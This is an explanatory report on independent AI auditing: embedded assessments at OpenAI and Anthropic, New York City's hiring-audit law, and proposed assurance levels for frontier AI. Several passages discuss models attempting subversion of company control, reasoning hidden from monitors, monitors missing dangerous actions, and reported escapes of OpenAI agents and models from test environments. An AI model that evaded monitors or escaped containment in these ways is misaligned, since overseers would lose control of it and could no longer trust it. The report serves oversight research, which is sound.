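On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. METR's work at Anthropic, which began in August before the September pledges, had already ended.

| Assessment | Time and staff | Systems and records |
|---|---|---|
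| METR at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026; about two and a half full-time staff | Data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use; private version of a risk report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; six people | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | In the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
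| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many past transcripts; safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training |

The conditions attached to this access differ too:

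| Term | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Employee interviews | METR held about 15 at Anthropic. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Transluce's published terms don't mention any |
| Payment | METR took none from Anthropic but used free tokens. Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
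| Publication limits | Apollo needs confirmation before it publishes what employees say. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Appeals | Transluce may go to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It may request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This condition seems valuable because a company may hesitate to refuse a reasonable request if it knows that the refusal will be published.

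The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. If Transluce found that the tests work on a released model but miss obvious deception in an internal one, its public report could include only the first result, and readers might conclude that the tests are sound. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which should prevent the worst misunderstandings. But the public would still not learn how the internal model behaved, even though Apollo and others consider internal use one of the main sources of risk.

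OpenAI has a reason for secrecy, since competitors could learn what an unreleased model can do from results about it. The agreement partly makes up for the restriction by giving the complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company and oversees safety independently of its management. People outside OpenAI would know how the committee responded only if it chose to tell them.

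### Talking to employees

Critics have objected most strongly to the rules on interviews. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

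Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if it saw one. If OpenAI declined and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions.

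There is a fair argument for requiring confirmation, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an assessor who published rumors would soon lose people's trust. The requirement to involve OpenAI before a conversation is harder to defend. It protects the company's secrets, but it also means that an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence must first tell the employer. That step is more worrying because OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

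OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. It also said there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

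Both descriptions seem accurate. Access to unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour is much more than outside testers used to get, but the program still falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion. He welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but also that it presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

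A confidential channel would solve much of the problem with interviews. Employees could speak to an assessor without the company's knowledge, and the assessor could look for documents or logs to support their claims before asking the company to comment. OpenAI could still check a draft for trade secrets, but it would not know who had raised the subject.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first substantial result of this kind of access came on 5 November, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help build better models could speed up progress beyond what companies and governments can manage.

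Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR interviewed Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and how much employees used AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

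The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval reflects only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

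Determining how much of the acceleration AI caused is harder still. The company might have progressed faster anyway, for example by buying more computers or hiring more researchers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

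News reports stated the main finding with fewer qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This statement omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on work that is hard to score.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version given to METR was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators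 implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. An outsider with only the public version could not have known this. METR could check the published claim against the company's own evidence, which makes this the clearest example so far of what inside access can add.

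In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The two had looked at much the same evidence but differed on whether a warning was due.

### Reporting on evidence that the company removed

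Readers can't examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions freely.

METR could say this because it had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

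A hypothetical case shows how an assessor can describe a gap without revealing what was in it. Suppose an assessor concludes that a company's monitors miss many dangerous actions. The conclusion rests on a public benchmark, some interviews and an internal list of 40 missed cases. The company removes the list because it would teach attackers how to avoid the monitors. The assessor could still tell readers:

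1. that the company removed one important piece of evidence;
2. that it was an internal record of the monitors' failures;
3. that it made the conclusion much stronger, and that the other two sources would not have been enough alone;
4. that the company removed it for security reasons, and whether the assessor found those reasons convincing.

Readers would learn nothing that would help an attacker, but they would know that the published evidence does not by itself justify the conclusion. They could then ask that a regulator or another expert see the list.

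Without such a statement, readers may think they have seen all the evidence, or they may assume the worst about a redaction that hardly mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a one-sentence statement much like the one at the start of the Hugging Face report. One sentence is enough when little is missing, but the November report was missing so much that METR needed a table.

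A company can also let the assessor see what it has removed from the public version of its report. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that the public version left out. Readers of the public version therefore know that at least one outsider has read the missing text.

These methods have limits. METR found some of the removed evidence hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive part. It also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report simple evidence, such as a count of incidents, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they could see what was redacted.

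Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic's right to redact was much broader, covering any non-public information. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive material, with the assessor keeping editorial control. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes closer to this, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

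Companies could also send the full report to someone allowed to read it, as OpenAI will do by sending Transluce's findings to a committee of its own foundation. A regulator would be more independent than that committee, and the EU's Digital Services Act already gives regulators the full text of platforms' audits.

### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make assessments useful now that companies have promised access. An assessor may spend months inside a company and still be unable to say whether its models are safe, because nobody has agreed on what would count as proof.

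Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, makes a detailed case for this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

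Her solution is to make the evidence more open, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. An assessor who reads secret evidence and reports a verdict contributes little to that process. METR's November report, for example, gave a verdict but had to leave out most of what other researchers would need to dispute it.

Apollo's answer is to start from specific claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that developers state what they believe about their models' safety and that assessors try to verify or refute it. At OpenAI it will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine the company's control over them or their successors:

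- training did not encourage subversion;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection supports the one about internal use. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its written reasoning, a search of that reasoning will find nothing whether or not the model is planning anything. Apollo therefore has to find out how much a monitor would catch before drawing conclusions from a search that finds nothing.

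Even then, the claim that models have never attempted subversion is very hard to confirm, though a single clear attempt would refute it. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempt. By a common statistical rule, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with this result is about 3 divided by the number of transcripts, or 3 in 10,000. If the company's agents complete a million tasks a month, there could still be 300 attempts a month, or 600 if Apollo's methods recognise only half of all attempts.

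These assessments will probably be better at finding false claims than at certifying true ones, but that is still useful. METR's pilot in March found unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks, and the company could fix them without anyone having to settle what a safe AI system would look like. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks more broadly whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A list of faults that an assessor found and a company corrected would be better evidence of meaningful oversight than the number of assessors the company admitted.

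### Security risks of letting people in

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. An assessor with a copy of a model's weights, or detailed knowledge of how a company trains its models, would be a valuable target for a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Assessors who sit among employees may also overhear secrets unrelated to their work.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can nevertheless be safer than sending material out. The company can provide the computers, check who enters the room and limit what leaves it. It can also vet and supervise assessors, keep them away from unrelated projects and require a cooling-off period during which they may not take certain jobs. These measures protect secrets but can undermine the assessors' independence. Supervision is especially likely to do so, because employees may not speak openly if somebody from the company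 is watching.

OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests at two external partners. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The models had reduced safeguards for the tests, and the partners' settings did not contain them. An organisation that asks to test a dangerous model therefore needs strong containment of its own.

Moving the tests to the company's premises would let the company monitor them and shut them down, but it would not remove this risk, since OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment in July. The main danger with records such as transcripts and training data is a leak, which a locked room with no outside connection would mostly prevent. Assessors who only need to read records should not face the same restrictions as those who need to run an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

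### Assessors who need the company's goodwill

METR and Transluce refuse payment from the company they assess, which avoids the usual conflict of interest in auditing. But they still rely on that company's computers and permission. METR has acknowledged that needing good relations with AI companies affected its judgement when it edited the Hugging Face report. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a similar reason to be tactful.

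The field is also small, and many of the people in it have worked together. Apollo and OpenAI had already collaborated on several studies, including one on training models not to scheme, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the new assessment as building on that work. Apollo will now judge, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages the behaviour their joint research was meant to prevent. The earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge of OpenAI's methods, but a reader might reasonably want someone without that history to check Apollo's conclusions.

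Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable independently. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, and the company plans to publish some of what it learns, but the public should not treat this work as an independent check in the way that it might treat METR's or Transluce's.

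OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Apollo and Transluce rely heavily on openness about their terms, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This lets readers discount a report if the conditions were poor, but it does not give the assessor any way to improve them.

An assessor needs someone to appeal to when it disagrees with the company. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of appeal process for serious or unresolved concerns, with a named senior employee accountable for the company's response. They also recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, whereas Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Transluce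 and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

As assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues propose escalating particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails to deal with them. Until such a route exists, an assessor who finds a serious problem and can't persuade the company's board to act can do little except publish whatever the agreement allows.

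## New York City's hiring law: required audits with weak enforcement

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies by invitation. In New York City, employers that screen job applicants with certain software must by law have an outsider audit the software every year and publish the results. The city began enforcing this law in July 2023, so researchers and state officials have had time to check how many employers publish audits and what the city does about those that don't.

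### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or make recommendations about people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. A program that rates CVs from 1 to 10 could qualify, but a spam filter doesn't.

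The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and narrowed its definition of a covered tool in a 2023 rule. A tool now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. The summary must stay up until six months after the employer last uses the tool.

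Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, although a general notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more.

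### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 36 of the women. Each group's selection rate is the number who advance divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
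|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 36 | 45% | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 |

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The law lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 if the employer publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

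### What the ratio misses

Calculating the ratio requires knowing each applicant's group, and many applicants don't say. Suppose another 20 people applied for the same job without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would fall to 36 out of 100, and the ratio from 0.90 to 0.72. The published audit would still show 0.90, along with the number of applicants whose sex was unknown.

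Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this kind of calculation in *Auditing the Audits* for the audits they had collected, and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if every missing applicant belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%, still high enough to cast doubt on a reassuring audit.

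In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In an example in the city's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but as a result the audits often include no ratio for Indigenous applicants.

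For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median can hide disparities in who gets selected. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have helped the European applicant who suspected that a hiring tool rejected people over 50. It doesn't test whether the tool picks suitable people either, so software that chose applicants by lottery would tend to score close to 1.00, at least in large groups.

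### Between yearly audits

An annual figure can conceal a fault that appears partway through the year. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every month, and the vendor releases a faulty update at the end of October:

| Period | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| November and December | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 0.50 |
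| Whole year | 600 of 1,200 | 550 of 1,200 | 0.92 |

The tool is now rejecting women far more often than men, but the annual audit shows a reassuring ratio of 0.92. If the employer had finished its audit in October, nobody would have to calculate the ratio again for a year. An auditor could find the change by comparing months in a dated log of each decision, the kind of log that EU law will require from hiring systems.

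Gerchick and colleagues found that some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. The summaries also don't have to give the tool's version number, so readers often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratio came from the software or from the applicants.

### What the auditor sees

An auditor needs only a table of each applicant's group and result to calculate the ratio. The law gives the auditor no right to the model, its source code or its training data. Wright and colleagues say that employers and the auditors they hire usually can't access these directly, because most employers rent their tools from a vendor. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) note that the rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

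Like the audits by Cathy O'Neil's company, audits under the city's law normally use records of real decisions, which can reveal a disparity but not its cause. The auditor also has to trust whoever supplied the records. According to Cen and Alur, the law allows an audit to leave out particular periods if its summary discloses this.

An employer can publish an audit based mostly on other employers' data. When several employers pool their records, one that contributes 200 of the 20,000 applicants can post the combined result. Its own results could be much worse without visibly affecting the total. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

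The auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator, so those scores don't measure how the tool treats people.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues ran the first large compliance check in October and November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

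They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time had published 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the students didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. The sample was also largely made up of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently. Still, an audit is of little use to applicants if a trained student can't find it in half an hour.

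By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. This was more than earlier searches had found, but the reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

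### Why a missing audit did not prove a violation

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. For example, two companies could rent the same CV-scoring tool. If the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, it needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, it doesn't need one. The tool may reject the same people at both companies, and outsiders can't see the weights.

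Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may think its tool falls outside the law's definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

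Auditors told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that some clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. A bad ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, while the city's fine for not posting an audit was small and unlikely. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the study could not prove it.

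In the larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which looks less favourable. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

### The state rechecks the city's work

A regulator, unlike a student, can ask an employer how it uses its software. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

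DCWP examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by a consultancy that sells these audits.

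The 17 were possible violations that nobody had fully investigated. Even so, the gap is large, probably because DCWP staff judged possible violations without using the department's formal workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office. The recheck probably also understates the wider problem, because all 32 companies had published an audit and it left out the many employers that published nothing.

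DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violators, and it received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, as the local news site Hoodline (2026) reported. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

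The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who received no notice may not know that software scored her application. The Comptroller found that DCWP could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power.

### The city's response and the changes of 2026

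DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

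But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of two complaints in two years would change very little.

The agency has since become stronger. In 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who once led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division that can support complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, even though much of the agency's recent work has concerned prices and subscriptions.

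It is less clear how much of this has reached the hiring law. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still discussed what might happen if DCWP carried out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. Neither measure would settle which employers need an audit.

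### A first market and some public data

Wright and colleagues describe New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, and they credit the law with opening a market for auditors and making more information public. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors and 22 vendors in the reports they collected. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to make compliance easier, and they use the experience to suggest improvements for other cities and states.

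The public data have been more useful for showing what was wrong with the audits than for comparing employers. Researchers learned about the missing demographic data and the random test scores only because employers had to publish something. Gerchick and colleagues have released all the results as an open dataset, which other researchers can use to test better measures before a legislature adopts one.

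The researchers also recommend that each audit identify the version of the tool and that employers send every audit to the regulator, DCWP, which would publish them on a public website. A central collection would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching and kept employers from overwriting old results. It would still leave out employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them. To find those employers, the city could require anyone using scoring software for hiring to register it and explain any claim that it needs no audit. DCWP could then check those claims.

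Other states have been cautious about copying the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires employers only to notify people, not to audit their tools. Courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, so an employer could benefit from favorable audit results and would not have to publish unfavorable ones.

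## Designing permanent institutions for AI auditing

In New York City, employers pick their own auditors and decide whether the law applies to them. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI see far more, but only while the companies let them. The most detailed plan for more permanent auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. It covers general-purpose AI systems that are no more than a year behind the best.

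Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will run a few pilot audits but does not aim to become a large auditor. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals, AI Underwriting Company, and some current and former employees of AI companies, and no donor provides a majority. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if companies adopted the plan.

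### Why audit the whole company

Suppose an auditor tests a company's main chatbot and finds that it refuses to help anyone build a weapon. The finding may be correct and still say little about the danger the company poses:

- The company may be running a riskier model internally.
- Engineers may loosen a safety filter the following week.
- A user may split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts.
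- A thief may copy the model's weights from a badly protected server and run them without any filters.

The paper uses the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions about the whole that are based on examining only one part. To avoid these errors, it recommends that auditors examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions about safety.

### Four levels of assurance

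A three-week audit can't justify as much confidence as a three-year one, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | What auditors see | What they might conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some documents and key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
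| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' inner workings, training data, detailed logs and safety-related internal messages; any system or decision on request | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself; collusion; compromised chips |
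| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; the hardware itself; premises at short notice | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it is determined to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

AAL-1 was already achievable in January 2026. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. With quick investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, at least $1 million for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

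The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These targets are realistic, but at both levels the auditor must assume that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but a company with a secret training run could pass. Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble an AAL-2 audit in length and technical access, although such an audit should also include interviews across departments.

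The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusion lapse when its assumptions stop being true. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If the company replaced a safety filter in April, a certificate issued in March would be flagged or downgraded until somebody reviewed the change. New York's yearly hiring audits have no such mechanism. There is not yet agreement on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review.

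### What the top two levels still lack

The hardest problem at AAL-3 and AAL-4 is completeness. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and testing the official models would not reveal it.

One partial solution is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it can explain. For example, 50,000 chips running for 30 days provide 1.5 million chip-days. If the company can document 1.4 million, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips for ten days. An auditor could therefore rule out only secret training runs larger than that. The auditor must also know how many chips the company has and be able to check that each documented run did what the company claims. "Proof-of-training" techniques for checking those claims are still at the research stage. The paper also suggests a simpler measure, rewarding employees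 who reveal unreported computing or theft.

Auditors also need ways to check secret material without taking copies of it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data, such as that a model passed a test, without revealing anything else. Current versions need too much computing power to be practical for large models. Researchers have used secure hardware to run tests that keep each side's material secret from the other, but only on small models that companies don't sell.

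Continuous monitoring creates a security risk, because a connection that lets an auditor watch a data centre could also let an attacker in. A data diode, a device that lets information travel only outwards, would reduce this risk. The paper's low-tech alternative is to station auditors inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at major banks and nuclear power plants.

### When a company refuses access

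The paper says that if a company refuses an auditor's request for a record without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an "adverse inference", which means counting the refusal against the company. An arbitrator would settle disagreements about whether a justification is adequate.

Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch 95% of its agents' harmful actions but won't show the records. Under a mild version of the rule, the auditor would report that the claim is unsupported, while under a stronger version, the auditor would presume that the true figure is much lower. The two accounting standards the paper cites as precedents are closer to the mild version. When an auditor can't get enough evidence, they require the auditor to qualify the opinion or give none.

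The mild version seems the better default, because a company may have a security reason it can't fully explain. Either version would improve on New York's hiring law, under which outsiders can conclude nothing from a missing audit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the hope of more work may give the auditor a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes banning lead auditors from owning shares in the company, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditor and client, and publishing everyone's financial ties.

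Professional rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that specialized in auditing frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit. The US has roughly five frontier laboratories, so even a firm that audited all of them for equal fees would get about 20% of its income from each. It would need other clients or a higher limit.

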